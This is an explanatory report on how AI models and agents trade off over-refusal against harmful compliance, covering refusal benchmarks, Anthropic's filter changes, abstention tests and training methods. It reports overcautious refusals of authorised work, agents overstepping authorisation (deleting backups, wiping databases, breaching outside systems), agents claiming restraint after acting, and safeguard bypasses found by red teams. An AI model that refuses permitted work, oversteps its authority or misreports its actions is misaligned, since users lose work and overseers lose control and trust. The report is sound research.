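Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger set. *BioTIER* (2026), a later test of refusals in biology, reports that OR-Bench covered 32 models and found that models that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. A developer could therefore do well on a test containing only harmful prompts by making its model refuse more of everything.

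Developers now publish both kinds of error. Anthropic tests its models on harmful and harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The Fable 5.1 system card gives these results for four models released in 2026. "With instructions" means the model also received the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its consumer app.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, with instructions | Harmful prompts assisted | Harmful prompts assisted, with instructions |
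|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |

The instructions made every model more cautious. For Sonnet 5, they prevented about 25 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful prompts and added between 9 and 10 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful, about 375 more harmless requests are refused for each harmful answer prevented. This could still be worthwhile, because many of the harmful prompts concern violence or child abuse, and people who are refused can ask elsewhere.

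These rates are low and mostly falling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model's rates are among the lowest of the company's recent models. Sonnet 5, however, refused slightly more harmless prompts than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, which refused 0.40% without instructions and 0.99% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 attributes most of the increase to prompts about explosives, where the model was sometimes too cautious with questions about safety procedures and regulation.

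But Anthropic ran all these tests without the safety classifiers that it uses in its products. Fable 5 scored 0.01%, one of the best results in the table, even though its classifiers blocked nearly all biology requests when it was released. The score correctly reflects how the model was trained, but it is almost no guide to what a biology student would have experienced in the app.

Comparing developers is harder still. Companies now compete on claims of fewer false refusals, but for scientific work these claims rest on "no shared evidence base", according to *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts.

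### Fable 5 and its biology filter

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI systems.

Anthropic deliberately set the biology classifier to block almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that the company's tests showed it could give a malicious person abilities they could not find elsewhere. Dangerous work can also look like ordinary research. Scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged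 that misuse could be catastrophic and accepted that legitimate users would be frustrated.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking the new model "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker one. A high value of H can't by itself justify blocking that question, since the answer is in school textbooks and gives nobody any new ability. But Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such questions from dangerous ones, and that could justify the block.

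Anthropic's best argument is that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it built a better filter. Everyone would have gone without the model, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about biology. Biologists were no worse off than under a delay, because a fallback gave them the Claude model they already had. This is a good defence of launching with a crude filter, but it gets weaker with each month the filter stays in place, and it assumes that Anthropic could not have built a better one before June.

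It is unclear how many people the filters affected. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early figure was that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but nobody outside the company had verified this. Even with an average that low, the filters could block one group completely. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate would be only 3%. The same outlet reports that programmers complained about blocks on routine questions about servers and system settings, but it gives no count of the complaints.

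On 7 August, after about two months, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Vetted researchers can apply for looser filters.

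An 85% cut could mean that the old classifier was needlessly broad, or that Anthropic accepted more risk. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 2 of them harmful, and the new one blocks only 150 of those. If the 150 include both harmful requests, blocking the other 850 had no benefit. If one harmful request is among the 850 now allowed, Anthropic has allowed one dangerous answer along with 849 harmless ones, and in biology the harm from that one could outweigh the benefit of the rest. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but it doesn't give the rate at which harmful requests get through.

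A company can also filter the public strictly while leaving a large gap elsewhere. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's risk report had disclosed 133 million exchanges with contractors without those classifiers, over about 11 months. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous users, so each exchange probably carried less risk. Still, turning the filters on for them would have inconvenienced far fewer people than blocking textbook biology for everyone.

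### The export-control order and the cyber filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

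It came back with a stricter cyber classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admits the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's account suggests that the stricter filter removed little danger. The company tested several less capable models and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It describes that work as routine defensive security that had fallen within the safety margin. If that is right, the stricter filter mostly blocked help that people could get from weaker models, and it interrupted more of programmers' ordinary work.

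The main evidence that the flaw was minor is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic had an interest in playing down a flaw in its product. A method that reaches only harmless material today might also help someone find a more harmful method, so fixing the flaw could be sensible even if nobody could do much with it. But Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which, if true, suggests the old ones were adequate.

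Anthropic relaxed some of its cybersecurity rules within weeks. Opus 5, released on 24 July, let any user look for security flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the finished program while defenders usually have the source. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5, and its classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests. This suggests that much of Fable 5's blocking added little protection.

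Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, adopted the same rule about source code, but Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because the new model was more capable. With its filters off, Fable 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into complete working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Its filters blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

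The filter seems hard to defeat. Trajectory Labs, an outside team, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working attack from that model alone. Another firm's automated attacker extracted useful information for only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. These results show that few harmful requests get through, but not that the safety margin has to be so wide, because nobody has published the same tests with a narrower one.

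### Evidence of risk or outside pressure

Anthropic changed how these filters worked several times in three months. The likely cause differs from one change to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Almost all biology blocked | The company's tests of the model's abilities |
| 11 June | Hidden limits on AI-development requests made visible | A public outcry |
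| 1 July | Stricter cyber filter | The Amazon report and the government's order |
| 24 July | Opus 5 allows searches for flaws in source code | A revised policy meant to favour defenders |
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks cut by about 85% | A retrained classifier, after complaints from users |
| 1 September | Wide cyber margin kept for Fable 5.1 | Tests showing greater hacking ability |

New evidence of risk best explains the launch filter and the margin for Fable 5.1. In both cases Anthropic had measured abilities that its earlier public models lacked, and it became more cautious accordingly.

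Anthropic made the change of 11 June in response to outside pressure. It had planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be building frontier language models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or test it fairly. Within two days of the launch the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and switched to visible fallbacks. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

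Anthropic said these limits were meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might be less careful. It also calls them "competitive use safeguards" in its system card. A rule that stops customers from building a rival product protects the company, even if it does not also protect the public. After the outcry, the blocks became visible but stayed in place.

The July filter is the closest thing here to a test of self-protective caution. The government's order made any further embarrassment more damaging to Anthropic, because the company had just lost its best public model for almost three weeks. By the company's own analysis, the Amazon report had revealed no ability that weaker models lacked, yet Anthropic tightened the filter and accepted more blocks on harmless work. If that analysis is right, at least part of the tightening probably protected Anthropic's access to the market more than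 it protected the public. The test is imperfect because the report also revealed a real gap in the filter.

The August change fits neither explanation neatly. Anthropic had a better classifier, which let it allow more harmless requests without necessarily allowing more harmful ones, but it cited no evidence that biology had become less dangerous. Complaints probably affected how soon it built the classifier. Fable 5's users saw a notice whenever they hit the filter, so they could complain about it, unlike American patients in the 1960s, who could not complain about missing out on drugs they had never heard of. That may be why Anthropic loosened the biology filter within two months instead of only ever tightening it.

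### Refusals on biology research tasks

Outside researchers have measured the combined effect of training and classifiers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on two sets of tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. In one routine task, the agent is asked for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, much like work on antivenoms. In the hazard tasks, the written request looks ordinary, and the danger becomes clear only when the agent analyses an attached file.

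The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They ran some models with two sets of agent software, which made 16 configurations, and gave each configuration every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazard tasks. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. The researchers did not test Fable 5.

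Most configurations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, partly because of how the tasks were designed. The experts wrote the hazard tasks to avoid words that a filter might flag, while the routine tasks contained many words like "pathogen". The low refusal rate on hazard tasks therefore shows that filters miss dangers hidden in data, but not that they would miss a plainly worded dangerous request.

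Not every refusal of a routine task is a mistake. Wintermute and colleagues say that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably draw the line in different places. A refusal means that the system was stricter than the scientific journals that published similar work. That burdens researchers, but an AI system, unlike a journal, may be helping a stranger carry out the methods step by step.

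The correlation between the two refusal rates, 0.91 across the 16 configurations, is more informative. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose together in a perfect straight line. As in OR-Bench, the stricter systems refused more of everything, so the systems differed mainly in caution and much less in how well they recognised danger. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because the configurations came from only four companies and those from the same company probably share a filter.

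Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which acted before the model had reasoned about the task. The filter for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think that filters react to the wording of a request and that models could do better by examining the biology. To test this, they asked agents to judge whether each task was safe rather than do it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of hazard tasks, up from 13%.

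That is weak support for letting models decide. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks when asked to judge them, about five times the rate when it was only asked to do them. Being told to look for danger seems to have made it more suspicious of harmless research as well. The researchers call their results on reasoning preliminary because the filters had blocked so many tasks that few were left for the models to judge.

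LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, led the test with American Wetware, and both would benefit from looser filters. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, American Wetware's Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". For safety reasons, the researchers have published only two of the 107 tasks, so outsiders can't easily check whether the routine ones are as harmless as they sound. *RefusalBench* avoids the problem of wording by keeping the wording of a request the same and changing only the biological target, for example from a human protein to one linked to a pathogen.

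Filters designed for single questions can also do more damage when an agent works through a long task. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, a 20-step task has about a 33% chance of being interrupted.

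## Do AI agents stop too often or too rarely?

When an AI agent makes a mistake, it may already have deleted a file or paid a bill. In tests published in 2026, most agents too often carried on when they should have stopped. Some too often stopped when they should have carried on, and at least one had both faults, refusing most of the work its user had authorised but going ahead with many tasks it should have questioned.

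An AI agent can be cautious in several ways. Suppose a user asks one to delete old customer records. The agent could refuse, or ask which records count as old. It could start deleting, find that some records concern an open lawsuit, and stop. It could also move the records to an archive, where the user can get them back. Researchers use the term "abstention" for refusing, asking or stopping instead of acting.

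Archiving helps because it reduces the loss from a mistake. If wrongly deleting the records loses 1,000 and waiting for an answer loses 10, then under the threshold formula the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1%. If wrongly archiving them loses only 20, the agent should ask only when the chance is above about 33%. The loss from asking also varies, from a few seconds when the user is at the keyboard to possibly a whole night when the user has left the agent running overnight.

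### What one-sided tests miss

Developers have mostly judged agents by the share of tasks they complete. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that this creates "compliance bias", an incentive for agents to go ahead without the information or permission they need. Suppose a manager tells an agent to give Sarah a bonus, and the company employs two Sarahs. An agent that guesses gets full marks half the time, while one that asks may run out of turns and get none. Some graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card number.

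Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents that rarely stop to ask. They track how many tasks their agents complete and how many turns they take, and an agent that asks sensible questions does worse on both. The drug officials of the 1960s and 1970s had the opposite incentive, because they heard about the harmful drugs they approved but seldom about the good ones they delayed.

For agents, as for chatbots, a test that counts only refusals of dangerous tasks does not show how often they refuse safe ones. Researchers can catch both errors with a paired test, in which each task has one version where the agent should act and one where it should not.

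### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test so far, with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software such as email, banking and file systems. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. For example, a user might ask the agent to email a named patient's record in one task and leave out the name in the other.

The pairs cover eight reasons to stop. An agent can spot five of them from the request and the available tools: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, contradictory instructions, a high-stakes action the user may not have thought through, and the lack of a necessary tool. The other three appear only after it starts work, when an essential tool fails, two sources disagree, or a new risk emerges.

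To pass the version where it should abstain, an agent must say that it is refusing or ask a question, and must not already have taken the action at issue. A computer check looks at what the agent did, and a language model judges what it told the user. Liu and colleagues' main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts gets zero, and so does one that always refuses. If an agent acts at random with probability q, its chance of passing a pair is

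q × (1 − q),

which is never more than 25%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. These are the results for four of them, with the average for all 17:

| Model | Correct where it should act | Correct where it should abstain | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.3% | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
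| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. The gap between the two averages probably understates how strongly the other models lean towards acting, because some of the failures at acting came from agents that tried the task but couldn't do it.

When a model passed the version of a task that called for acting, it was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the paired version that called for abstaining. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information, so the agent usually had the warning before it failed.

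### Judgement and readiness to stop

A model can score badly because it can't tell the two kinds of task apart, or because it can but needs too much evidence before it will stop. Liu and colleagues separated these with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of should-abstain tasks where it abstains) − z(share of should-act tasks where it abstains).

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that abstains equally often on both kinds of task has a d′ of 0, however cautious it is. Across the 17 models, d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o, the oldest proprietary model tested, to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were nearly equal, at 1.78 and 1.73, so Opus 4.7 had the better record at abstaining mainly because it stopped more readily.

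Opus 4.7's readiness to stop also led it to abstain needlessly on 18.8% of the tasks where it should have acted, compared with 5.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Half of the tasks in the test call for abstention, surely far more than in ordinary work. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks and should stop on 20 of them. At the measured rates, Gemini 3 Flash would fail on about 11 of the 20 and stop needlessly on 53 of the rest. Opus 4.7 would fail on about 4 and stop needlessly on 184.

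Opus 4.7 would therefore get 7 more of the dangerous tasks right than Gemini 3 Flash, but it would also make 131 more needless stops, or about 19 for each extra task it got right. That trade is worthwhile if wrongly going ahead does more than about 19 times as much harm as a needless stop. However, many of Gemini 3 Flash's failures were silent halts, where the agent did nothing and didn't explain why. If those count as harmless for both models, the threshold rises to about 36. Opus 4.7 would be the better choice for managing bank accounts, and perhaps the worse one for drafting reports that someone will read anyway.

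An agent should also stop more readily when its action would be hard to undo, but the models did not. About half of the pairs were requests to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest were requests only for information. In the versions where the models should have abstained, they refused or asked 63.0% of the time on requests for changes and 62.0% on requests for information.

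In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that it could make the new booking before giving up the old one. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user with no flight. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took the action and then told the user they had held back. This is rare but worse than an open mistake, because the user has no reason to repair it.

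### How far to trust the scores

Each model's score is based on a single attempt at each task. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed on 16% of the tasks where it should have abstained. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it changed on 37%. Their overall scores moved by only about 3 percentage points between runs. But each paired score is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so the test can't establish whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Opus 4.7 is better.

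Language models also wrote the tasks and the simulated software. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 of them well designed, which suggests that obvious errors are rare but doesn't settle what a good assistant should do in debatable cases. For example, Liu and colleagues want an agent to ask for confirmation when a user asks it to post their salary on the company's chat channel, but some of these users will know exactly what they are doing. Nobody has tried the tasks on human assistants, who might not reach 100% either.

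The test also counts it as a failure when an agent halts without explanation, because the user learns nothing. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where agents should have abstained, and counting those runs as passes would raise the best paired accuracy to 74.7%. Even so, agents went ahead in many cases where almost anyone would want them to stop. Three models tried to send $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

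### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also do damage while completing a harmless job. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in programming agents, which can read, change and delete files on a user's computer. In one scenario, the user asks for a quick tidy of a folder containing five files. Two are rubbish, but another that looks out of date is a backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products the researchers tested deleted the backup.

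The full test has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI exceeded what the user had authorised in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in, so a company that buys a cautious model may still get an agent that often exceeds its authorisation.

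How often an agent oversteps also depends heavily on what the user spells out. In matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to touch, but did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed the list. Few people write such a list before asking for a cleanup, so a test that includes one will make agents look safer than they are in ordinary use.

These rates don't show how often agents overstep in daily work, because Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios with a trap that a careless agent would fall into. They also scored overreach separately from whether the agent finished the job, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. OpenHands may have a low rate partly because it asked questions that users would have found tiresome. But Qu and colleagues also cite real damage by a Replit agent, which destroyed more than 1,200 records in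 2025, and a Cursor agent, which erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

AI laboratories have had trouble with their own agents too. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

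### Agents that stop too often

The clearest case of an agent stopping too often comes from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, although their main concern is agents that proceed too readily. They gave seven models 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server maintenance. In 120 of them, the agent lacked necessary information, confirmation or permission. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything the agent needed. With no special safety instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 7 of those 24 tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, completed 22.

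Opus 4.6's extra caution made it only a little safer. It went ahead with 46 of the 120 tasks where it should have paused, compared with 59 for the Llama model. It therefore stopped 13 more hazardous tasks than Llama, but it also wrongly blocked 15 more authorised ones. The test had five times as many hazardous tasks as authorised ones. If the two kinds had been equally common, Opus 4.6 would have wrongly blocked almost six extra authorised tasks for each extra hazardous task it stopped.

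With a sample of only 24 tasks, Opus 4.6's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The researchers also produced all 144 tasks by varying 24 originals, so the tasks are less independent than 144 separately written ones would be. The result is good evidence that the model was too cautious on this kind of work, but it is a poor basis for ranking the model against others.

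Telling a model to be careful can make it stop too often. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian added a written safety policy, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, down from 19, because it kept asking for permission the user had already given. But GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models completed more authorised tasks with the policy than without it.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split. A strict instruction to check everything before acting raised Gemini 3 Flash's paired accuracy from 40% to 63% but lowered Opus 4.7's from 59% to 51%. Opus 4.7 got better at abstaining, but its needless abstentions also rose from 19% to 41% of the tasks where it should have acted. A warning that corrects a reckless agent can make an already careful one too cautious.

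### Refusals that lead to more refusals

An agent's caution can also change within a single conversation. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, filled the start of a conversation with examples of an agent refusing harmful requests, such as one to send all of the user's money to a suspicious account. They then gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded how often it refused. The table shows results for four of the seven models they tested.

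| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |

Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text before them, which probably explains the rise. Qwen3-30B barely changed, so the effect isn't inevitable. It is unclear how much the effect matters in practice, because the researchers wrote the refusals themselves and few real users make 20 harmful requests and then ask for their bank balance. A more realistic worry is that a mistaken refusal, perhaps by an overcautious filter like Fable 5's, makes the next mistake more likely, but the experiment did not test this.

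A long conversation alone doesn't make agents refuse harmless work. When Sun and colleagues had agents complete 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request, all seven models became safer by 9 to 52 percentage points, and their skill with tools stayed the same on average.

Safety training reduced performance on ordinary tasks much more. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. The share of harmful requests the model handled safely rose from 44% to 91%, but its accuracy on ordinary multi-step tasks fell from 64% to 17%, largely because it stopped using its tools. Some of that fall may reflect lost skill rather than caution, since the training changed the whole model, but the result for a user is much the same.

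Agents can become safer with a much smaller loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told agents built on 12 models that they could quit a task when they were unsure. With explicit instructions on when to quit, the agents' average safety score rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness fell by 0.03. But the study used tasks designed to carry some risk, where quitting is often the right choice. An agent that had learned to quit might lose more helpfulness on routine work, where quitting is rarely the right choice.

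### When a person has to approve each step

Many agents ask the user for permission before each risky action. This works only if the user reads the request. In a 2026 article about its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts.

Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, but it does explain why they might stop reading. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and 1 request in 2,000 is harmful. A user who spends ten seconds on each request reads for 33 minutes a day and meets a harmful one once every ten working days, so catching it takes about five and a half hours of reading. A user who approves everything without looking saves that time and is right 99.95% of the time, but approves the harmful request too. Researchers call this habit of approving without reading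 approval fatigue. Each extra prompt about a harmless action makes it worse, so an agent that asks too often can end up less safe than one that asks only about the actions that matter.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This saves time, but it doesn't protect against actions that finish before anyone can interrupt.

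On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of those questions needed an answer from users.

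## Ways to set an AI agent's caution, and the limits of the comparison

Developers can adjust an agent's caution through its training, rules about what it may say or do, and checks on who is using it. Regulators and courts have tried versions of most of these methods on people, so the older cases give some idea of which are likely to work. The parallels are inferences from those cases, not findings of the AI studies.

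### Training on both errors

If a developer penalises an agent only for harmful actions, the agent can score well by refusing everything. Penalising needless refusals as well removes that shortcut. In Leaver's model of utility regulators, the bias disappeared once outsiders learned of both kinds of mistake. American drug reviewers changed the timing of their decisions after 1992, when new fees gave them a reason to worry about delay. Anthropic now asks for evaluations of users' wellbeing that cover both over-refusal and overcompliance.

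Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, describe a training method from Microsoft Research called MOSAIC. It has an agent work through each step of a task like this:

1. The agent writes a plan and proposes an action.
2. If the action looks risky, it runs a safety check. This covers possible harm, whether anyone could undo the action, changes to permissions, and warning signs in what its tools have returned.
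3. It then acts, asks the user, or refuses and gives a reason.

During training, the agent attempts each task four times. A language model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns a point for each win and half a point for each tie. Comparing whole attempts lets the training favour an agent that refuses at once over one that stops only after opening a sensitive page. When the researchers gave each attempt a single score instead, one model refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% under pairwise comparison.

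The researchers then tested the method on harmful tasks paired with harmless versions. They trained the first three models in this table. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received only the three-step structure and a way to refuse, which they had previously lacked.

| Model | Harmless tasks refused, before | Harmless tasks refused, after | Harmful tasks refused, before | Harmful tasks refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
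| Phi-4 | 43% | 19% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 15% | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 23% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 19% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 91% |

Only Phi-4, which had been by far the most cautious, refused fewer harmless tasks afterwards. It also became easier to attack, with malicious instructions planted in a user's request succeeding 28% of the time, up from 19%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method corrects each model's main fault, and the table mostly supports this. But the reward has no separate penalty for refusing a harmless task, which may be why such refusals rose in both Qwen models.

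Whether these changes are improvements depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a needless refusal. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 tasks are harmful. At the measured rates, Phi-4 would refuse 2,376 fewer harmless tasks and 6 fewer harmful ones, or about 400 harmless tasks for each harmful one. Qwen3-4B would refuse 990 more harmless tasks and 3 more harmful ones, a ratio of 330 to 1. If a harmful task does 100 times as much damage as a needless refusal, Phi-4 got better and Qwen3-4B got worse. If it does 1,000 times as much, the opposite is true. Refusal rates also don't capture every change. In another test, Qwen3-4B completed 85% of ordinary tasks, up from 44%, largely because it stopped getting stuck in long loops of reasoning.

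Developers can also reduce over-refusal without retraining a model. A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, the list usually still includes a word that would begin a helpful answer. Their method runs the model twice, once normally and once with an instruction to refuse, to identify the words associated with refusal. If both runs favour the same first word with nearly the same confidence, the method strengthens the refusal. Otherwise, it weakens it.

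Across three small models, refusals of harmless questions fell by about 10 percentage points on average, while refusals of malicious ones barely changed. However, the malicious questions seem to have been easy to recognise, since the models refused more than 99% of them even before the change. The result is encouraging for questions such as how to "kill" someone in a video game, but it is little evidence of how the models would handle requests whose danger is disguised.

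### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that learns to sort requests into safe and unsafe can treat the same question differently depending on its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives an example. The researchers asked the company's o3 model in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. It answered fully when the question read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was a little more suspicious.

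Their alternative, called safe-completion, scores the answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. Its reward in the final stage of training is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.05. A general answer that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it.

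Under OpenAI's old policy on crime, the model refused any request that looked too much like asking for advice on wrongdoing. OpenAI rewrote the policy so that the decision depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A model may now describe car thieves' methods in broad terms, but it must still refuse to help someone who says they want to blow up a building.

To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their safety training, then compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, but the gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small. Most of the gain in helpfulness therefore came from replacing bare refusals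 of malicious requests with explanations and alternatives. Some of those requests may not have been malicious, because the automatic grader tended to label ambiguous prompts that way.

The evidence on over-refusal is stronger in biology. On 620 prompts that were dangerous or only looked dangerous, the new version was as safe as the old one and about half a point more helpful. Yuan and colleagues also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%. Since the researchers were testing their own employer's method, the outside reviewers' ratings deserve more weight than the automatic grades.

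Safe-completion can also make a model more cautious. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the figures that o3 had given for the fireworks circuit and offered general safety guidance instead. OpenAI counts this as a success, but a licensed fireworks technician would have found o3 more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a related method that makes refusals more constructive but deliberately doesn't change which requests the model refuses, so wrong refusals would be less annoying but just as common.

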